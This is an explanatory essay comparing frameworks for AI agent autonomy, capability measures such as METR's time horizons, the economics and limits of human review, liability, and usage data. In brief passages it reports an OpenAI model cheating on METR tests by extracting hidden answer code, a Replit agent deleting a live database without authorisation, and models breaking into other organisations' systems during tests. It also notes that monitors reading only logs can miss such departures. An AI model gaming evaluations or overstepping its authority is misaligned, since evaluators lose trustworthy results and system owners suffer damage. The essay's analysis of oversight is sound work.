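*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) stays closer to the SAE driving levels, from which it adapts its autonomy scale. It rates each agent on autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people), the complexity of its goals, and generality.

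| Level | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Act only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1, restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2, partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
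| A.4, high | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Oversees the system outside those circumstances |
| A.5, full | All tasks | Nothing |

Each level combines an ability with a human duty, and a system can match the ability at one level and the duty at another. Suppose a system can do every task in an accounts department without help, but the finance director still makes the critical decisions. The system is at A.5 judged by its abilities but at A.3 judged by the director's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang avoid this ambiguity by defining their levels by the user's role.

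The adaptation also changes who handles the fallback. An SAE Level 4 car performs its own fallback, but at A.4 the principal oversees the system once it is outside the circumstances it can handle. The human's duty is therefore closer to that of an SAE Level 3 user.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3, and a Waymo car at A.4. Duties modelled on driving don't always fit systems that aren't cars. An A.2 principal must be ready to take control at any time, like the driver of a Level 2 car, but ChatGPT-3.5 only wrote text, and its users could check an answer whenever they liked. AlphaGo chose every move in a game of Go without help, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it A.3 because people started and ended the games and dealt with technical problems. That rating is reasonable if the task is running a match, but it is too low for playing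 Go.

Their other ratings preserve distinctions that a single ladder would lose. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo is rated G.1 for generality (a single speciality) and Claude is rated G.3 (several kinds of task). The efficacy rating distinguishes software that recommends trades to an investor from software that makes trades worth millions by itself. A developer can raise a model's efficacy by connecting it to a trading account, without changing the model.

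At A.5, the top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, the principal has lost control. They consider this undesirable unless the system's effects are fully contained, its capabilities are limited, and it is reliably aligned with human aims.

### The case for combining capability and automation

Many professions use grades that combine skill and independence. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate with less supervision as they improve, so a patient can infer something about both from a surgeon's senior title. It also makes sense to ask whether an AI system can do a job well without supervision, and a single level is easier to remember than four ratings. SAE's committee similarly combined the division of work with the driving conditions for simplicity.

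Such levels are also useful to regulators, because an agent's risk depends on both its ability and its independence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without levels, a regulator might apply identical rules to very different agents, which would burden harmless ones or leave dangerous gaps in oversight. They suggest that periodic review may be enough for an A.1 agent, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

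Improving a system's ability and reducing human checking can have opposite effects. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day and gets 2% wrong, and a clerk catches 90% of the mistakes. Two wrong refunds go out each day. The company then buys a better model, which gets only 0.5% wrong, and stops checking. Five wrong refunds now go out each day, even though the model makes a quarter as many mistakes. On a combined ladder both changes count as a step up, so a regulator can't tell from the new level which of them happened or whether customers are better off.

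Surgical grades work because senior surgeons assess a trainee's skill before the hospital reduces supervision. A combined AI ladder could work the same way if each level limited a system to the most independent role that tests had shown it was ready for. Neither OpenAI's stages nor Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale includes such tests.

### The OECD AI Capability Indicators

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators, which rate only capability, using five levels in each of nine domains. Six domains concern thinking and communicating: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, learning and memory, and critical thinking, including about one's own reasoning. The other three are vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence.

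On the language scale, a Level 1 system matches keywords, as a basic web search does. A Level 3 system reliably understands and conveys meaning in several languages. A Level 5 system handles tone and humour, thinks critically and keeps learning as it is used. The OECD's experts put the models behind ChatGPT at about Level 3 and Apple's Siri at a low Level 2. These ratings don't depend on whether a person reads the system's answers before acting on them.

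A level can still cover large differences. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at Level 2 for social interaction, but GPT-4o is better at solving social problems, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity. In problem solving, the experts found that language models could work with problems in everyday language, a Level 3 ability, but were nearer Level 1 in the kinds of problems they could handle.

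Autonomy plays a small part in one scale. The experts on creativity regard autonomy as a key part of notable human creativity, and the higher levels of their scale depend on a system's intentions and its ability to assess its own work. But they treat human oversight as a separate matter for policymakers.

The OECD released the indicators as a beta version and asked for continued input from AI researchers and psychologists. The ratings describe AI systems from GPT-4o's generation. The finding that language models struggle with reasoning, for instance, is out of date now that models can complete programming tasks that take a person days.

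### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures capability in units of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In a shorter account with the same title, METR (2025) said it chose task length because AI agents often had the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

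METR first pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program usually scores the result. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. A curve of this kind has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

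where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how fast success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only two hours.

The hours in a time horizon are hours of human work. METR states in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. It estimates GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If GPT-5 is five times faster, a task at its horizon would take it about 27 minutes.

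An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had worked for over seven hours, but METR put the model's horizon at about 1 hour 20 minutes. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, however many days the agent took.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who doesn't know which group their task falls into still needs to check the work.

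How long someone can safely leave an agent alone depends on what it is allowed to do, how much harm a mistake would cause and how soon anyone would notice. A person can delete a customer database in seconds, so the task is well within the time horizon of any recent model, but few companies would let an agent do it without asking. An agent with a horizon of a few minutes might sort letters unattended for weeks if staff can easily find the ones it misfiles.

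Banyan Hill's newsletter nevertheless said that METR's chart shows how long an AI system can keep working "before it gets lost, stuck or needs help". *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which uses METR's data to study the software business, warns against this reading. The mistake is understandable, since agents do work without human help in METR's tests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) correctly defines the horizon by how long humans take to do tasks that a model can solve "autonomously" half the time. But an agent that fails in a test environment does no damage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use task length to measure goal complexity, which they rate separately from autonomy.

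Horizons have grown so quickly that METR has trouble measuring them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and, from METR's revised estimates, 3 hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In March, however, METR (2026) noted that none of its roughly 230 tasks took a person more than 30 hours, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

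Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. An employer who stopped supervising the model because of the largest figure would be giving it more freedom on the basis of results inflated by cheating.

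*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, appeared on 20 November 2026 and uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

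The models did worse on work that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on programming tasks therefore does not mean a model can do any week-long job. METR also compares the models with someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, who would take longer than an experienced employee to do the same work.

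In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between tests and ordinary work is large and growing. Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which show much shorter horizons than people had projected from METR's chart. This is mainly an objection to the projections, and it fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. Like METR's horizons, the ones Naam cites measure capability, though under more realistic conditions. They do not show how much work the companies hand over to AI.

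## 2025 to 2026: the autonomy of AI agents as a decision separate from capability

In 2025 and 2026, researchers at the University of Washington and engineers at ExxonMobil published frameworks that treat an AI agent's automation level, which both groups call autonomy, as something people choose. The agent's developer chooses it in the University of Washington framework, and the company that uses the agent chooses it in the ExxonMobil framework. Both groups accept that capability affects which choices are sensible.

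### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define each level by the role of the agent's user. They illustrate the levels with five versions of one agent. All five use the same model, tools and computer, and receive the same request to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | How the user controls it | Example from June 2025 |
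|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes lines of code while the user does the research | The user makes the plan, and the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | The user can edit the plan and the agent's work, and can take over at any time | OpenAI's Operator, despite its name |
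| 3, consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which topics to explore | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4, approver | Works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval | The user approves or refuses, and can specify in advance which actions need approval | Devin, a programming agent |
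| 5, observer | Produces the whole report | The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the user answers questions at both. Before writing the report, the Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it. The Level 4 agent chooses a casual, bulleted format itself and asks the user only to confirm it.

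The five versions have the same abilities, so the differences between them must come from the developer's choices. Feng, McDonald and Zhang go further than "Levels of AGI" and argue that a powerful model is useful at every level. Someone learning a language may want a collaborator that leaves some of the translation to them, even if it could translate everything itself. They recommend Level 1 for high-stakes expert work and Level 4 for tasks with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they make exceptions for sealed test environments and for work so complex that a person's changes would make it worse.

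In this framework, a user can also be another AI agent. If a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. A Level 1 agent might therefore take all its instructions from software, with no human involved. Someone would have to trace the requests back to a person to find out what work people still do.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an independent body, such as a government agency or a non-profit organisation, should issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools, instructions and environment. To get one, a developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. A new tool or environment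 could invalidate the certificate, because an agent that gains access to a database, for example, can take new actions for which it should seek approval.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy certificates could improve AI companies' safety frameworks, which often set their thresholds by what a model can do unaided. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another needs its user to approve one step. A test without a user would classify only the first as dangerous. But if the second agent's user would simply click "approve", the two are about equally risky.

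### ExxonMobil's two scores

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil say the five roles describe the human's part clearly, but they object that the framework has no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what harm might follow at each level. In their own framework, they score capability and allowed autonomy separately.

| Grade | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what people do |
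|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | "Hands on": do the task and call the agent for single steps |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | "Instructions on": ask for advice, decide, and carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined | "Eyes on": supervise the agent's actions, and approve them or be able to undo them or limit the damage |
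| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | "Mind on": set goals and limits in advance and deal with exceptions |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | "Mind off": set policies |

Reviewers first grade the system's capability, which sets the highest autonomy grade they may consider. They then use the company's existing risk assessment to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower grade if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to run at A1 to A3.

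The procedure depends heavily on whether people can undo what the agent does. A programming agent that saves its changes in a version-control system can qualify for A3, because a programmer can restore the earlier version. Zheng and colleagues don't regard the commands an agent sends to a chemical plant as reversible in this way.

ExxonMobil's first example is a C4 system that repairs drilling data and runs at A3. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", it sends the request to one component that locates the gaps, then to a second that works out their cause from the logs, then to a third that starts the repair. Each component alone would be C3, but the engineers graded the combination because the ability to pursue a goal through several stages comes from how the components work together.

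The risk of corrupting other data ruled out A4. The engineers considered A3 acceptable because staff can check the results against the original data and reverse the repairs. The company could also have run the same system at A2, with people carrying out the repairs it recommends, and could move between the two grades without reassessing the system's capability.

The second system, graded C3 and run at A2, helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. The engineers have no independent record to check its answers against, and interpreting those answers often takes undocumented experience. Badly sized equipment is also hard to replace, so the system only gives advice.

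ExxonMobil's ceiling works less well for simple machines. A thermostat would be C1 at most, which would limit it to A1, where a person starts every action. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, but none of their autonomy grades fits a machine that does one small job unsupervised. The grades rise with the size of the job as well as with independence, from a single task at A1 to an organisation's operations at A5.

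The engineers defend A2 for the oil-field system by arguing that a mistake will be a bad recommendation, which a human reviewer can catch. The protection this gives depends on how often reviewers catch mistakes.

### When a human review is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how the catch rate affects the choice of automation level. Reviewing every output is worth the cost if

*e* × *d* × *H* > *c*

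where *e* is the share of outputs that contain an error, *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, *H* is the harm that an uncaught error does, and *c* is the cost of one review.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and gets 2% of them wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company $500. A clerk checks each payment and catches 60% of the errors. Each check saves the company $6 on average, which is more than its $4 cost, so the checks are worth keeping.

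| Situation | Error rate | Share caught | Harm per error | Harm prevented per check | Keep the $4 check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 2% | 60% | $500 | $6 | Yes |
| Better agent | 1% | 60% | $500 | $3 | No |
| Far better agent, very large invoices | 0.1% | 60% | $50,000 | $30 | Yes |
| Original agent, inattentive clerk | 2% | 10% | $500 | $1 | No |

The agent in the third row makes a twentieth as many errors as the original, but it still has a human reviewer because each error is so expensive. In the fourth row, the company would save money by removing the clerk, which would raise the automation level even though the agent is no better. Someone who knew only that the company had stopped checking payments might wrongly conclude that it had bought a better agent.

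The company in the fourth row could also try to improve the checking. For the original agent, a check saves more than it costs if the clerk catches more than *c*/(*eH*) of the errors, which is 4/10, or 40%.

### Whether people catch an agent's errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured a catch rate for programming. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained an error that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

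Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had a result. If the clerk in the invoice example fixed the same share of errors, each $4 check would prevent about $3.94 of harm, so the company would be slightly better off without the check.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a hidden error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager therefore couldn't have found the bad reviews by asking people how sure they were. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

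Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Regular users of AI agents had had plenty of practice in delegating, but they were not measurably better at checking than the other participants.

Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. The samples are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

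The 39% figure may not apply to a workplace. Two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, whereas the invoice agent makes one error in fifty, and people may check less carefully when errors are rare. But the participants were aged 19 to 35 and mostly of intermediate skill, so experienced engineers reviewing a familiar program might do better. Many studies of oversight share this limitation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks.

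Giving reviewers more information about how the agent worked doesn't necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists each step it takes. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used it for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in an online shopping basket, although the browser showed only two.

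The researchers then tried three new displays with another 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, even though the agent had carried out one of the steps incorrectly. They found the most errors with a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

In the final study, the researchers compared an improved version of this display with the original list of steps. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the list, a difference too small to mean much. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both cases, and that the gain came from no longer rejecting correct ones. They found errors faster with the new display,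 but when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the list. The researchers suspect that the display's green ticks contributed to this higher confidence, since they marked requirements that were met only by the agent's own assessment.

Reviewers also look for different things depending on what they expect from AI. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) changed their criteria when the code was labeled as written by a language model. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors and looked for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who trusted it less looked harder for logic errors. A company that measures how often its reviewers catch one kind of error therefore can't assume they catch other kinds at the same rate.

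*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing the output alone, and need to supervise agents during the work. This can prevent harm that a later review would only discover. But participants in the studies of Magentic-UI found a running list of the agent's steps long, repetitive and tiring to read, which suggests that supervisors will need more than such a list.

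### What the calculation leaves out

The four numbers in the review formula are set independently, but changing one can change the others. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to the repair, but careful checking also takes time. At $40 an hour, $4 pays for six minutes. A 10.8-minute check would cost $7.20 and would have to catch 72% of the invoice agent's errors to be worth it.

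The catch rate may also fall as the agent improves. Bara (2026) proposes *HAIF*, a way of organising teams of people and AI that has not yet been field-tested, and warns that experienced staff may gradually lose the ability to spot errors once they stop doing the work themselves. Bainbridge had made a similar argument about plant operators. Suppose the invoice agent's error rate halves to 1% and the clerk, who now sees fewer mistakes, catches 40% of them instead of 60%. Each check then prevents $2 of harm, instead of the $3 it would have prevented at the old catch rate. This strengthens the case for dropping the check, but partly because the clerk has become worse at spotting errors.

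Reviewers can also introduce errors. In the trial of Google's diagnostic system, the supervising physicians' edits made the diagnosis worse in about a fifth of the scenarios. If a clerk who checks invoices wrongly blocks 1% of the correct ones and each delay costs $100, the average benefit of a check falls by about $1.

A reviewer who sees only the finished work and has no access to outside information cannot catch some errors, however carefully they read. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented reference, which can look exactly like a real one, with authors, a title, a journal and a year. The reviewer has to search for the cited paper to find out whether it exists. Early in 2026, about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that did not exist.

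The timing of a review matters as well. An agent may take a hundred steps before anyone looks at the result, and a check after an irreversible step comes too late. Li and colleagues work out how far apart checks can be. If each step has a probability of at least *p* of being right, given that the earlier steps were right, then *L* steps in a row are all right with a probability of at least *p^L*. To keep this probability at or above a target *τ*, the longest stretch between checks is

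*L* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

With *p* at 95% and a target of 50%, people should check at least every 13 steps, which means eight checks in a task of 100 steps. If each check has a 99% chance of correcting any errors, the chance that at least one check leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8%. If reviewers manage only 39%, as in the programming experiment, that upper limit rises to about 94%. Frequent checks therefore help little unless the reviewers are good at correcting errors.

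The formula also uses an average harm, which can hide a small chance of ruin. A company might accept a hundred $500 errors but be unable to survive a single $50 million error. The law also sometimes requires human oversight regardless of the cost. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

A company deciding whether to pay for reviews will count only the harm it has to pay for. If a wrong payment costs a supplier $500 and the supplier can't recover the money, the company may lose almost nothing, and it will stop the reviews too early. Liability law can correct this by making the company pay, but someone first has to decide which company is liable.

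### Who is liable when an agent does harm

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes agents as producing results that neither their developers nor the businesses using them can fully anticipate. This fits awkwardly with negligence law, which generally requires people to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, makes a proposal that borrows from Britain's law on automated vehicles. It sorts agents into five levels by how many functions they have, whether the user or the agent decides when and how the agent acts, and how much access the agent has to the outside world. Users would remain mainly liable at Levels 1 to 3, where they are clearly in charge, and liability would move towards developers at Levels 4 and 5, although the brief's summary instead has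 the shift begin at Level 3. "Developers" includes both the companies that build the underlying model and those that turn it into an agent. The law would often hold them jointly responsible, so that a victim would not have to work out which one made the mistake.

Soder and colleagues think strict liability, which would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care, may be appropriate at the highest level. They consider it unlikely to suit Levels 1 to 3. Whether it suits Level 4 would depend on whether safeguards, such as approval for purchases, reduced the risk enough. They also suggest copying the British scheme in which insurers pay victims first.

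They recognise that if liability moves away from users, someone who expects to pay nothing might deploy a Level 5 agent carelessly. They therefore want users to keep a duty to choose an agent sensibly and to supervise it as far as they can.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a company responsible for the driving only after the government has authorised its vehicle, a decision that depends partly on what the vehicle can do. Interface acknowledges that no similar authorisation exists for agents. A court applying the proposal would have to decide whether a user was in charge even though no regulator had established what the agent could safely do alone.

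Soder and colleagues hope the scheme will encourage developers to build agents with more points at which users can intervene, since this would reduce the developers' liability. But the experiments on reviewing suggest that a developer could add an "approve" button, move its agent from Level 5 to Level 4 or 3, and leave the user liable for errors that most users would miss. The brief would partly prevent this by asking developers to provide safeguards where research shows that human oversight falls short. A court could go further and ask whether a reasonable user would have caught the error with the information on the screen.

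Under an older legal rule, employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) considers it plausible that courts could extend this rule to AI agents. A business that used a Level 5 agent might then be liable because it had delegated the work, whereas Soder and colleagues would move much of the burden to the developer. The two approaches could be combined if the business paid the victim and then recovered some of the money from the developer.

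Courts and tribunals have refused to treat software as the responsible party. Li and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, contrary to the airline's policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal disagreed.

### Whether acting without help is itself a capability

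Many researchers would object that autonomy can't be separate from capability, because working without help is itself a capability. *Defining AI Agents* defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. ExxonMobil's engineers also include independence in their capability scale, where a C5 system can run an entire operation by itself.

Even Feng, McDonald and Zhang come close to treating autonomy as capability when they propose a way to measure it. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate it counts as Level 5. If it fails, evaluators let a user approve or refuse its actions, then let the user give advice, and keep adding help until the agent succeeds. The result is the smallest amount of help the agent needs, which is a measure of capability. If a developer made an agent that passes alone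 consult its user before every step, its level would be lower by their definition, but the first round of their test would still put it at Level 5.

The objection is right about the ability to work without help, which evaluators can test. But whether people let an agent work without help is a separate fact about how they use it. Similarly, a newly qualified driver may be able to drive alone but still have an instructor in the passenger seat. "Autonomy" can mean either the ability to work without help or the permission to do so, and much of the disagreement comes from using the word for both.

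The five roles can obscure the fact that capability still matters, because an agent needs skill to involve a person at the right moment. At Level 3 it has to recognise when the user knows something useful, and at Level 4 which actions are serious enough to need approval. An agent that can't tell a harmless command from a destructive one won't reliably ask before the destructive one, whatever level its developer chose. The developer can reduce this dependence on the agent's judgement by having other software block certain actions, such as all payments, until a person approves them.

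A limit on authority also has little effect if the agent ignores it, because the agent then has more independence in practice than its official level allows. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database without authorisation, at a time when nobody was supposed to change the code. In 2026 several leading AI developers reported that their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks during tests and entered other organisations' computer systems.

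ExxonMobil supplements instructions with controls in its data-repair system, which passes the user's identity to every tool it calls, limits how many times it can repeat an action, and keeps a record that nobody can alter. Such controls matter more as models improve. A weak agent may stay out of a database because it can't work out how to get in, but a stronger one stays out only if the controls block it or it follows its instructions. Greater capability can therefore make an agent's actual independence harder to limit.

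Automatic monitoring doesn't fully solve this problem. Li and colleagues point out that if an agent departs from its authorised goal in only one of two runs, but both runs leave identical records, a monitor that reads only the records can't identify the run in which it happened. Adding more monitors that read the same records doesn't help. Someone has to supply outside information, for example by checking that the account an agent paid belongs to the supplier.

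An autonomy certificate would therefore need evidence about the agent's behaviour as well as its design. The developer would have to show that the agent stops when it should, even when that leaves the task unfinished. Once an agent is in use, a company can compare the autonomy level in its policy with logs of what the agent did, when it asked for approval and how often a person stepped in.

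## 2025 to 2026: measuring how much work is handed to AI

Researchers need records of real use to measure how much work people hand over to AI, and AI companies hold most of those records. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from customers' conversations, programming sessions and their own research departments. Some figures show who does the work and who makes the decisions, while others show how often an agent succeeds.

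### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people use its Claude models for. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, through which companies' software sends requests to the model. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. Claude sorted the anonymised transcripts by how the user and the model had worked together.

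Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five patterns, two of which count as automation and three as augmentation. The automation patterns are directive conversations, in which the user hands Claude a task such as writing a cover letter and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which Claude does the task and the user gives it feedback as needed. In the augmentation patterns, the user asks for an explanation, improves a piece of work together with Claude, or asks for comments on their own work, such as a cover letter they have drafted.

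| Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Directive conversations (part of automation) | 27% | 39% | 32% |

Anthropic thought the rise in automation up to August might reflect better models and more experienced users. By November the automated share of conversations had fallen. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. It had also switched to a newer model to classify the conversations, which could explain a little of the change. If the fall is real, people handed work over to Claude in a smaller share of conversations while its capability was improving.

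In business use through the API, Anthropic classified about three-quarters of the records as automation and 64% as directive, compared with 32% directive in chat. A company's program might ask Claude which of several headings to file an email under, take the answer and go on to the next email, with no user present to discuss it. The API shares may be somewhat too high, though, because each record contains a single request and response, and Anthropic would count any follow-up separately.

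Claude also estimated that it had succeeded in 67% of the chat conversations but only 49% of the API records, where use was more automated. Anthropic thinks chat users may do better because they can explain what they want and correct mistakes along the way.

The Index can show who performs a task within a conversation, but not who checks the result afterwards. A lawyer might ask Claude for a translation of a contract, get it in one reply and spend an hour comparing it with the original. Another user might exchange ten messages with Claude about an email and then send the final version without reading it. Anthropic would classify the first conversation as automation and the second as augmentation, although the lawyer supervises the work much more closely.

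### Leaving the decisions to Claude

In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic added a separate rating for AI autonomy, which measures from 1 to 5 how far users leave decisions to the model. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated because Claude does all the work in one go, but it involves little autonomy because there is not much to decide. Augmentation can also involve a lot of autonomy, for example if a couple spends an evening discussing a holiday with Claude but lets it choose the route, the towns and the hotels.

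These autonomy ratings don't follow success rates closely. Requests for help with software and with everyday life both averaged about 3.5, but Claude estimated that it succeeded at 61% of the software requests and 78% of the everyday ones. Part of the reason people gave it about as much freedom with software may be that programmers can run the code to check whether it works.

API users gave Claude less autonomy on average than chat users did, even though they automated more. Companies apparently set up narrow tasks that leave little to the model's judgement. People in countries with higher Claude use per person also tend to give it less autonomy and to use it more for augmentation.

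A model produced all these ratings by reading transcripts. Anthropic compared the new ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, and trusts them for the direction of a difference but not its exact size. The wide gap between chat and API use is therefore more informative than a change of a few percentage points in three months.

Later data may be harder to compare with these figures. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) combined chats with conversations in Cowork, its agent for office work, under the name "Claude conversations", though it also published separate results for each. If more people start using Cowork, which is built to carry out whole tasks, the combined automation share could rise even if the way people chat stays the same. The June edition also reports the first findings from a survey about how people think AI is changing their work. Anthropic launched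 the survey in April because usage records do not cover what happens outside a session.

### How much freedom programmers give an agent

Programming sessions leave better records, since the agent's actions appear in a log. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A single automation level would describe these sessions badly, so each part of the work needs its own rating, as in the four-stage model from 2000.

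A model classified these sessions too, but Anthropic could check some of its labels against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is good evidence that the model recognised the type of work, but weaker evidence that it correctly identified who made a decision, because a list of changed lines doesn't show whose idea the change was.

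Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, from February 2026, looked at how long Claude Code works before it stops and how often people step in. Most stretches of work lasted under a minute, but the longest 0.1% nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were only part of the cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or started giving it bigger jobs.

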